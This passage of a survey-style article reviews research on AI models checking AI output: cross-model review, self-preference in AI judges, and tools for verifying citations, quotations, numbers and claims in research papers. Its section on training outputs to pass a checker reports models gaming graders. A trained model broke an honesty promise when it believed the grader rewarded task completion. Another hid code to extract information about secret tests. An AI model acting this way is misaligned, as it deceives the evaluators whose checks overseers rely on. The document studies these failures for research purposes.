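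The gain may have come from using a different model from the generator, or from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors. Either would explain why two GPT-5.4 reviews found about ten points more than two Claude reviews. To separate these explanations, Song would have needed GPT-5.4 to write some of the artifacts too. If Claude then became the more useful checker, that would favor using a different model as the explanation, while capability would be the better explanation if GPT-5.4 remained ahead.

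The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses works out to 0.31, somewhat below the 0.4 or so that is common on benchmarks. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

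On the tutorials, which are closest to a research report, all six outside conditions (30% to 42%) scored higher than all four Claude conditions (17% to 25%). Fresh Claude did best on code. These breakdowns have no significance tests, and the scoring may distort them, because an automatic matcher compared each flag with a Korean description of the planted error, while many of the fresh Claude reviews were in English. The language mismatch can't fully explain the low tutorial scores, because the other Claude conditions, mostly in Korean, also scored low.

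Checkers from other developers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge, which accounted for 9.4% of their mistaken flags by a rough keyword count. In most of these cases, the checker flagged a feature or tool specific to the generator as nonexistent. A checker with older training data could make the same mistake with recent findings in a research report.

The study has one author. Besides the run of Claude self-reviews with unreliable records, Song excluded 14 outside reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output. The remaining Claude records contain no raw model output, so nobody can fully verify them. No one audited the matcher by hand, and it counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms. Results varied a lot between runs. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh runs, and the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors across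 the available combinations. The headline comparison used the highest value for each kind of pair.

Two smaller tests gave different results. The first used analyses of 12 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. In three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of 43 known errors and Claude found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, but that total combines six reviews. At most 15.5% of any checker's flags matched a known error. Song also reanalysed older public data in which models looked for errors in 900 responses. A mixed pair of models found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the model that had written the responses, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

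### Self-correction without outside feedback

The easiest check is to ask a model to look again in the same conversation. In Song's experiment, this second pass scored lowest and was the only condition significantly worse than a fresh review. This is partly because Song prompted Claude to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, then scored only what the second pass reported. Pooling both passes gives a fairer comparison. In one run, the two passes together found 53 of the 150 errors, while one self-review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 77.

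Song cites earlier evidence that the problem is general. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models became less accurate when they revised their answers without outside feedback. In a survey from the same year, Kamoi and colleagues attributed the failure to models' difficulty in finding their errors. That suggests self-checking may work better when the model receives new information, such as a failed test or the text of a source. But the 2024 results predate most models that check themselves while reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that an extra self-check may be redundant for these models rather than harmful.

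### Disagreement as a sign of error

A second model can also signal a possible error without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They recorded the probability that the second model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. If the second model finds the tokens improbable, the answer is suspect. The measure is

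exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p),

where T is the number of tokens, p is the second model's probability for each one, given the question and the preceding tokens, and the sum runs over the answer. A related measure is the second model's uncertainty about what should come at each position, whatever the generator wrote there. Both are cheap, since the second model reads the answer once and writes nothing.

The usual score for such a signal is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across all the pairs tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 and the generator's uncertainty scored 0.59. When the generator is confident in a wrong answer, its uncertainty can't reveal the error, but the second model's surprise may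 still be high.

Gorbett and Jana also compared several ways of using a second model, on pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Signal | General knowledge, multiple choice | Trivia, with a source passage | Trivia, from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model answers yes or no to "is this correct?" | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
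| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers the question itself, and software compares the answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Generator answers ten times, and software measures how much the answers vary | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model for only a yes or no was nearly useless on three of the four tasks. The checkers in Lu and colleagues' study, by contrast, reasoned before giving a verdict. Having the second model answer the question itself worked much better in mathematics but took more compute. On trivia answered from memory, it did no better than sampling the generator ten times and checking how much its answers disagreed.

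The signal fails when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the generator. When Qwen2.5-7B read trivia answers by Mistral-7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, its surprise scored 0.42, meaning it was slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On trivia with a source passage, surprise generally worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the generator. On general knowledge, the gap in accuracy made no difference, and the best pair was two models of the same size from different families. Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that a differently trained peer is enough for such questions, but the second model in that pair was 15 points more accurate than the first.

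All seven models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and in every pair the second model was at least as accurate as the generator. Surprise can also reflect wording, so a correct statement phrased unusually may look suspicious. This would matter more in a report than in a one-word answer.

### Self-preference

A self-check could fail because the model has the same blind spots when checking as when writing, or because it favours its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the second possibility with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models summarised news articles, then judged their own summaries against those of other models and people. All three favoured their own, and GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, self-preference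 rose as recognition improved. The researchers did not treat this correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference.

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts reference judgments of quality from a judge's scores for its own responses. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) looks only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than another model's. In one set of results, 11 judges still chose their own answer in 40% to 68% of these cases on average. But a judge choosing at random would do so in 50% of them, and a judge that failed a question may well be guessing when it compares the answers.

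Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge favours itself, it should choose its own losing answer more often than the other model's. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones.

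The remainder came mostly from certain tasks and some of the larger models. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 23 points. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer judges on criteria that software can verify. In one task, 12 models read programs and predicted whether each would pass a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to accept a failing program when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 6 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, and it rarely accepted failing programs from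 other model families.

Better models fail on harder problems, so their failures could be harder for anyone to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that the 12 judges found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15, while gpt-oss-120b's fell to about 1 for the programs hardest to assess. On a separate test of following instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so.

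GPT-5 may favour its own style, or it may misread a problem when writing the program and misread it again when checking. Either would lead it to accept more wrong programs, but the remedies differ. Disguising which model wrote the program would help against favouritism but not against a repeated misreading, which requires a checker that reads the problem differently. In the instruction-following test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Judges showed more self-preference when picking the better of two outputs than when judging each criterion separately, so a self-check may be less biased if the model answers a list of specific questions than if it chooses between reports.

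Changing the checker also can't remove a preference that all the models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which is compatible with no effect (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). But every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The models were choosing what appealed to them rather than looking for errors, but a checker from a different model family may still share the generator's preference for fluent model prose, particularly when comparing it with human writing.

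### Selecting and training outputs to pass a checker

The experiments so far use the checker to examine finished work. A system can also use a checker to choose its answer, for example by generating answers until one passes. Wrongly accepting an answer then does more damage. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator gets a question right in half of its attempts, the first accepted answer is right 90% of the time. If it gets the question right once in 20 attempts, this falls to 33%. If it never gets the question right, every accepted answer is wrong, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass, assuming the checker's verdicts are independent.

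An average can hide this problem. Suppose a generator is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the other 20%. Checking once and discarding the rejected answers raises accuracy from 80% to 97.4%, but leaves some questions unanswered. Trying again until the checker accepts something brings accuracy back to 80%, because the checker eventually passes a wrong answer to every question the generator can't solve. Lu and colleagues' prediction for resampling assumes that the generator has some chance of success on every question. A research agent runs the same risk if it rewrites unsupported claims until they pass, but not if it deletes them. Running the same checker again on the final version will reveal little, because it misses most of the remaining errors.

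Training on a checker's verdicts changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader makes mistakes, the model may learn to produce what the grader scores highly rather than what is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

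Good behaviour and grader-pleasing behaviour look the same when the grader rewards good behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

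Training gpt-oss-120b with rewards for cheating on tests had a similar effect, increasing the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 versions were intermediate ones that OpenAI did not release, and the tests covered mainly coding. These results don't show that a generator will tailor a research report to a checker that reads it once. But Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in everyday use as a grader, and some models look for whatever will judge them. On tasks designed to reveal reasoning about the grader, the two o3 versions reasoned about it explicitly in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. A checker from another developer gives little protection if the generator's developer trains it on the checker's verdicts,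 because training would then reward the errors that the checker misses.

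## Experiments on checking claims, quotations and citations

A checker that examines a cited claim may be testing whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words or number, whether it supports the claim, or whether the claim is true. A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI procedure that had to assess the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, using only passages that fact-checkers had written about other claims. One passage gave the source of a different statement as "A prank website called React 365". Two calls to a model quoted this as evidence against the vegan claim, a third call agreed that the claim came from a prank website, and the procedure returned the verdict "refuted". Software had confirmed that the passage contains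 the quoted words, but the passage concerns an unrelated news story and has only the number 365 in common with the claim. It is therefore no evidence that the vegan figure came from a prank website, and presumably the figure did not.

A claim can also be false even though its source supports it, as when a summary accurately reports a mistaken paper, or true but unsupported by the source its footnote cites. Ordinary software can often check whether a source exists and contains certain words. Deciding whether the source supports a claim requires interpreting that document, and deciding whether the claim is true may require weighing a whole literature.

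### Does the source exist?

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) started with 982 real physics references and left 356 unchanged. A language model altered details such as an author, the year or the web address in another 300, and turned the remaining 326 into references to plausible papers that don't exist.

Their system, CiteCheck, searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication. A language model then compares the reference with that publication and scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck labels a reference "fabricated" if it scores below 1.25 and "exact" if it scores 7.25 or more. A score in between means the paper is real but some details are wrong. The researchers chose these thresholds using 190 references and tested the system on the other 792. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right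 (100 is perfect).

| Checker | Fabricated, from memory | Fabricated, with search | Wrong details, from memory | Wrong details, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 52.1 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 58.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9 | 90.0 | 45.8 | 70.1 |
| CiteCheck | – | 98.3 | – | 81.7 |

Search mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest checker without web search, but overtook GPT-5.4 with it. Replacing the model inside CiteCheck also made little difference to how well it caught fabricated references.

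Wrong details in a citation are harder to catch because they resemble legitimate variations, such as a shortened author list. A checker that only follows links will also pass an invented title if the link leads to a real paper. CiteCheck sends mismatches between the title and the linked paper to a second model call for review.

These scores probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. One model wrote all the errors, and 85% of the original references led to the preprint server arXiv, which is easy to search. The system could mistake a genuine technical report or old book for a fabrication if no database lists it. A third of the test references were fabricated, whereas HALLMARK assumed 2% for a conference, and at that lower rate a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

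### Does it contain the quoted words or number?

Comparing a quotation with the source's text stops invented quotations, but not mistakes like the one about the prank website.

The main obstacle to checking a citation is often getting the cited text. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, looked for free full copies of 992 works cited in 23 papers and retrieved 57.6% of them. The rate was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 works they couldn't retrieve, 231 had no free copy anywhere on the web. In an audit, 93% of the downloaded files were the right paper. In the remaining cases, the software could reject a genuine quotation because it was searching the wrong document.

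Numbers are harder to check than quotations because the same number can appear in many places. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers in which AI research agents reported their own experiments. The agents' working files were public, so the researchers could look for the run behind each number. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result and couldn't trace 53.

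Of the 53 untraceable numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run, so they were not obviously invented. For instance, one paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. A check that only looks for the value somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of untraceable numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a mechanical checker with two further tests. One compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that label a matching value in the files (E). The score is

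|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

where the bars count words. It rises with the number of shared words and falls when the label is long and generic. A match needs a score of at least 0.12. The other test repeats the search with up to ten nearby numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. The real number must outscore all of them, which guards against coincidental matches.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker accepted the number because the files contained 0.87487 under a label that included the words "entropy" and "bits", a match that scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker didn't accept it because the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11.

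The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching file entries. It wrongly accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers (36%), while the mechanical checker accepted 7. The next table covers the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, 94 of which were traceable.

| Check | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 traceable numbers accepted |
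|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| AI checker | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Mechanical checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Both the AI and the mechanical checker | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The AI checker wrongly accepted 11 numbers and the mechanical checker wrongly accepted 6, but only one number was in both groups. If their errors were independent, about two would be expected (11 × 6 / 35). The counts are too small to prove independence, but they show none of the excess overlap that is usual between two language models. The AI checker also accepted all 51 traceable numbers that the mechanical checker had accepted, so requiring both to agree would not have rejected any more traceable numbers.

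However, 43 of the 94 good numbers remained unconfirmed. In the sample held back for the final test, an estimated 57% of the numbers that the mechanical checker did not confirm were traceable. An unconfirmed number therefore needs a closer look, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

The AI checker saw only the entries that the mechanical search had selected, and it might have done better with access to all the files. The labels are also imperfect. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". A second annotator agreed with the first on 94% of 48 numbers.

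AI judges had also graded the integrity of these papers, including whether the methods they described matched the code. Of 30 submissions, the benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts on at least 93% of the criteria. Rerunning one judge would therefore have made its verdicts look reliable without showing how much they depended on the choice of judge. The judges also ran in different software with different file access, so the model alone may not explain the gap.

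### Does the source support the claim?

A checker that reads only a paper's abstract may miss the relevant evidence, but giving it the full text doesn't always help. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) uses both in stages. First, GPT-5.4 reads the abstract and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or contains too little information. The system fetches the full paper only if the abstract contains too little information. It then selects up to two passages closest in meaning to the claim and asks GPT-4 to decide.

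On a small test set of 91 claims, the staged system was right 86.7% of the time. The best model that read only abstracts scored 82.2%, a difference of about four claims. The abstract was enough to settle two thirds of the cases. GPT-4 scored 81.3% with full-text evidence, slightly worse than with abstracts alone. When a language model replaced the staged system's usual method of selecting passages, accuracy fell to 83.3%, apparently because the model picked passages that were on topic but weren't strong evidence.

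The models differed in how readily they accepted a claim. In a larger set of 565 claims, GPT-5.4 answered "too little information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 34% of the claims for which the abstract contained too little information. Used alone, GPT-5.4 would raise many false alarms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would let many unsupported claims through. Sadeghi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 first because an answer of "too little information" triggers a closer reading.

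The contradictions in the test were easier to detect than usual because GPT-3.5 had created them by negating real sentences, which often leaves an obvious "not". Misleading citations in real papers tend to be subtler, for example dropping a condition or presenting a tentative result as firm.

Mocan and colleagues tried to check whole manuscripts. Their tool, RefVerifier, finds each sentence with a citation, retrieves the cited paper, locates relevant passages and chooses among "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "not enough information". On eight manuscripts, it matched the human annotator's verdict 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the tool was usually more cautious, rating 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". The study used only one annotator, and most of the citations were sound, so it provides little evidence of how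 many bad citations the tool would catch.

Much of the difficulty in checking a citation is finding the right passage. On 100 citations from biomedical papers, the tool's model reached the right verdict 72% to 73% of the time when the researchers supplied the relevant passages. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% when the tool found the passages itself. One of its top three passages contained the evidence 98% of the time for abstracts, compared with 68% for full papers.

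A paywall can also produce a false alarm. Reviewers who tried the tool reported that it sometimes retrieved only the free opening pages of a paper and then returned "not supported" instead of marking the source as unavailable. A record of which pages the checker had read would let a person distinguish these false alarms from claims that the source doesn't support.

Automatic checkers can also differ in how many claims they flag as unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI answers, which summarise users' posts. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims, and a language model flagged 11.0%, most of which MiniCheck also flagged (8.7% of all claims). The true rate is unknown, though both checkers found more unsupported claims in finance than in any other subject. A pilot's reported error rate could therefore be almost three times as high with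 one checker as with another, even if its comparisons between subjects remained valid.

### Is the claim true?

To judge whether a claim is true, a checker has to find evidence and decide what it shows. Pavlíček and colleagues tested only the second step by giving every checker the same passages for each claim and not letting it search for more. They selected 300 claims with reference verdicts based on professional fact-checks: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. The passages combined relevant material with similar material about other claims.

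The researchers compared a single judge with three methods that use more computation: a larger model, a majority vote over five runs of the same model with the passages in a different order, and a procedure they call a Tribunal. In a Tribunal, two model calls propose quotations as evidence for or against the claim. Software checks the quotations, and an auditor model then reads them without being told which side the proposer thought they supported. If the auditor agrees with the proposer, the quotation counts, unless a further rule excludes it. Software derives the verdict from the quotations that count. If none count, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers scored as a verdict of "too little evidence".

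In the table, 9B means nine billion parameters, and a decided verdict is any verdict other than "too little evidence".

| Checker | Right, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of decided verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| One 27B judge, same family | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| One 31B judge, another family | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Five votes by the 9B judge | 196 | 212 | 77% |
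| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |
| Tribunal, 27B with the 31B model as auditor | 164 | 168 | 77% |

The larger models did worse mainly because they declined to decide more often. One claim named two men who had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, but the two larger judges didn't, because the passage gave no evidence for the names. The reference verdict was "supported", so their more literal reading counted as an error. A stricter answer key might have changed the ranking.

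The Tribunals lost for a similar reason. Across six combinations of models, they were right on 153 to 164 claims and abstained on almost half. When a Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, about as often as a single judge. The software's rules caused some of the abstentions. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, but the figures in three passages were between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three single judges refuted the claim, but every Tribunal abstained. In at least one Tribunal, the auditor agreed with the refutation, but a rule excluded the comparison because the claim didn't mention a time period.

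Using an auditor from another family made the Tribunal's verdicts no more reliable or independent. When the 27B judge was wrong and the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the auditor from another family and 24 of 52 with the 27B auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. The two larger judges came from different developers but made very similar errors. They scored 0.78 on a measure similar to Goel and colleagues' κ, compared with 0.52 for the 27B judge and its 9B relative.

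Pairing a cautious model with a more decisive one helped more. Replacing the 27B judge's verdicts with those of a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor, all from one model family, raised the number of right answers from 156 to 186. But the 9B judge alone also got 186 right, using much less compute.

The researchers used models that were small by current standards, compressed them, switched off their reasoning, and developed the judge's instructions with the 9B model. The vote's gain of 3.3 points over a single judge was also uncertain (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). The study shows that a larger or unrelated checker isn't automatically better, but it doesn't show how frontier models would rank.

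The researchers also removed all the relevant passages. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38, including the one about veganism. Every Tribunal verdict was based on a genuine quotation. Most of the 38 matched the reference verdict, so some of the remaining passages may have been relevant by accident. But a quotation alone doesn't show that the checker had the evidence it needed.

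### What retrieval adds

Searching can give a checker information that neither model learned in training, but it can also return the wrong pages. In an earlier test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the 9B judge archived web pages that a search had selected. The judge was right on 50 of 100 claims in one set and 39 of 100 in another. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024), an early checker that searches for evidence, splits an answer into individual facts, runs Google searches for each one and judges it from the short snippets in the results. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports, and it was right on 55.9%. About 59% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have done slightly better. SAFE wrongly flagged 59% of the supported sentences,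 because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document and rarely fits in a snippet.

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues used as a checker, had the opposite problem. It flagged only 1% of the supported sentences, but its published scores imply that it accepted about 70% of the unsupported ones. It tended to accept a sentence if the source was on the right topic.

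Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves documents, generates detailed follow-up questions about each one and searches again if it has too little evidence. It wrongly flagged 12% of supported sentences and accepted roughly 20% of unsupported ones, for an overall accuracy of 83.4%. All three systems used GPT-4.1, so the differences came from how they searched and read. Checking cost about $1.16 per claim, or $46 for a report with 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost of the report to about $8, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

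### Experts and the answer key

These accuracy figures depend on the answer key, and experts make mistakes when they write one. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of these hidden test claims. Because most of the test claims were wrong, this figure mainly reflects missed errors and doesn't estimate the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims. But if an answer key missed that many errors, an AI checker that found them would be marked wrong.

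The researchers' remedy, which they call Audit-then-Score, allows the answer key to be revised. An AI checker, the challenger, judges every claim and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the current key. An expert compares that evidence with the reasoning behind the existing answer and changes the key only if the challenger's case is stronger. The researchers score the challenger against the revised key, then repeat the process with a better challenger. The key's accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

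In the first round, experts corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the test claims after seeing a correct argument from the AI. They resisted a wrong argument on 13.3% and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one on 2.8%. On 11.2%, the expert and the AI were both wrong, and they corrected none of these errors. A process that looks for disagreement can't find an error that both sides share, although a later challenger may expose it.

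The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 over three rounds of revision. Together, these rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

The method can also bias the answer key towards the systems that helped revise it. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two rounds and then scored highest on the resulting benchmark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the general danger and plan for experts to review the key again after enough revisions. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing collections of claims, including SciFact, where its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after the researchers reviewed the cases where it disagreed with SciFact's key. Such a review can only raise the score, because it never examines cases where the checker and the key were wrong in the same way.

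Huang and colleagues also replaced the experts with AI agents. Each agent judged the test claims alone, then chose between its own answer and another agent's. In every pairing, the final answers were more accurate than the other agent's answers had been alone. All three agents used OpenAI models, and two used the same model with different search procedures. At least some of the benefit therefore came from combining different evidence, and it did not require models from different developers.

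### Disagreement on everyday claims

Researchers can measure how often checkers disagree even without an answer key. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five systems, including Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, 1,000 claims from users of the fact-checking platform Lenz. Each system had to choose "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". Their verdicts differed on 672 claims, including 211 that at least one system rated "true" and another "false".

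Jordanov runs Lenz, which has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot isn't enough. The study also can't show which system was right. Some disagreements were only about whether a claim was "true" or "mostly true", and human fact-checkers often disagree about such labels too.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) repeated the comparison with new claims and newer models. This time every system could search, the instructions defined each verdict, and there were five verdicts to choose from. The systems still disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims, but one answered "true" and another "false" on only 3%. Because several things had changed at once, that improvement can't be attributed to search alone. Depending on the pair, two systems chose different verdicts on 24% to 51% of the claims. If a person had to review every such disagreement, cross-checking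 would save much less work than it might appear to.

### When both models read the same bad source

Retrieval can create a new kind of shared error, in which two models accept the same false statement from a page they both read. Suppose each model has a 95% chance of reading the statement correctly and repeating it. Even if their reading errors are independent, both will accept the false statement about 90% of the time. Training the models on different data wouldn't help, since the error comes from the page. If the checker only has to decide whether the page supports the claim, it would be correct to accept the claim.

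The error may also appear in many sources. Mocan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Greenberg, which traced how an unfounded claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority through repeated citation. A checker that counted agreeing papers could mistake the repetition for strong confirmation. Pages written to deceive cause the same problem. Full Fact found a chatbot linking to fake news articles as evidence.

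Checkers can end up citing each other. In the August comparison, the researchers tried to block Lenz's website from the search results, but Google's tool didn't allow it. The site still appeared among the sources in 39 of the 5,000 runs, and in 10 of them the system cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim it was checking. If the two verdicts matched, they would look like independent confirmation even though one had informed the other.

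*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether sources are independent, giving less weight to those that share authors or institutions or are close together in the citation network. When one paper cites another, the system also opens the cited work to check whether the citing paper exaggerated it. The researchers tried the system on a paper that claimed a speed advantage for a quantum computer. It collected 11 sources, but four of the supporting papers each shared at least four authors with the original. It also found three independent rebuttals and two independent benchmarks. The researchers report only this case and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

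## Experiments on finding errors in whole research papers

A checker that reviews a whole paper has to choose which claims to examine, so it may miss an error because it misjudged the claim or because it did not examine it. AI systems have reviewed submissions to conferences such as AAAI-26 and Agents4Science, but researchers need papers with known errors to measure how much such reviewers miss.

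### Errors planted in recent preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of any model tested. They prepared four versions of each paper. They left one unaltered to measure false alarms and planted four errors in each of the other three: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one "general" issue, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Across the three altered versions, each paper received every combination of error type and severity (subtle, clear or blatant) once. One paper had too few equations to alter, so the total was 357 errors rather than 360.

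For example, one paper reports that a new method is about 200 times faster, cutting a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered version gives 6 minutes, which doesn't fit the factor of 200. A blatant citation error changed an upper bound on the energy of cosmic rays to a lower bound. Some of the subtle errors were trivial, such as "affect" in place of "effect".

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, using Claude Opus 4.7 with each of the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewing tools, and the last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system.

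Skepthical divides the work among four modules. The first checks numbers. A Claude model and a GPT model separately list the paper's numerical statements, and software keeps only those that appear in both lists. Another model then rereads each quoted passage without knowing which number the others reported, and Python code does the arithmetic. The second module translates equations into a form that computer algebra software can test. The third downloads cited papers and compares them with the paper's claims, and the fourth collects general criticisms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models.

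The table includes an extra test of GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt. The last two columns show what share of each system's flags on the unaltered papers the scoring procedure judged clearly wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Wrong flags, astrophysics | Wrong flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
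| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
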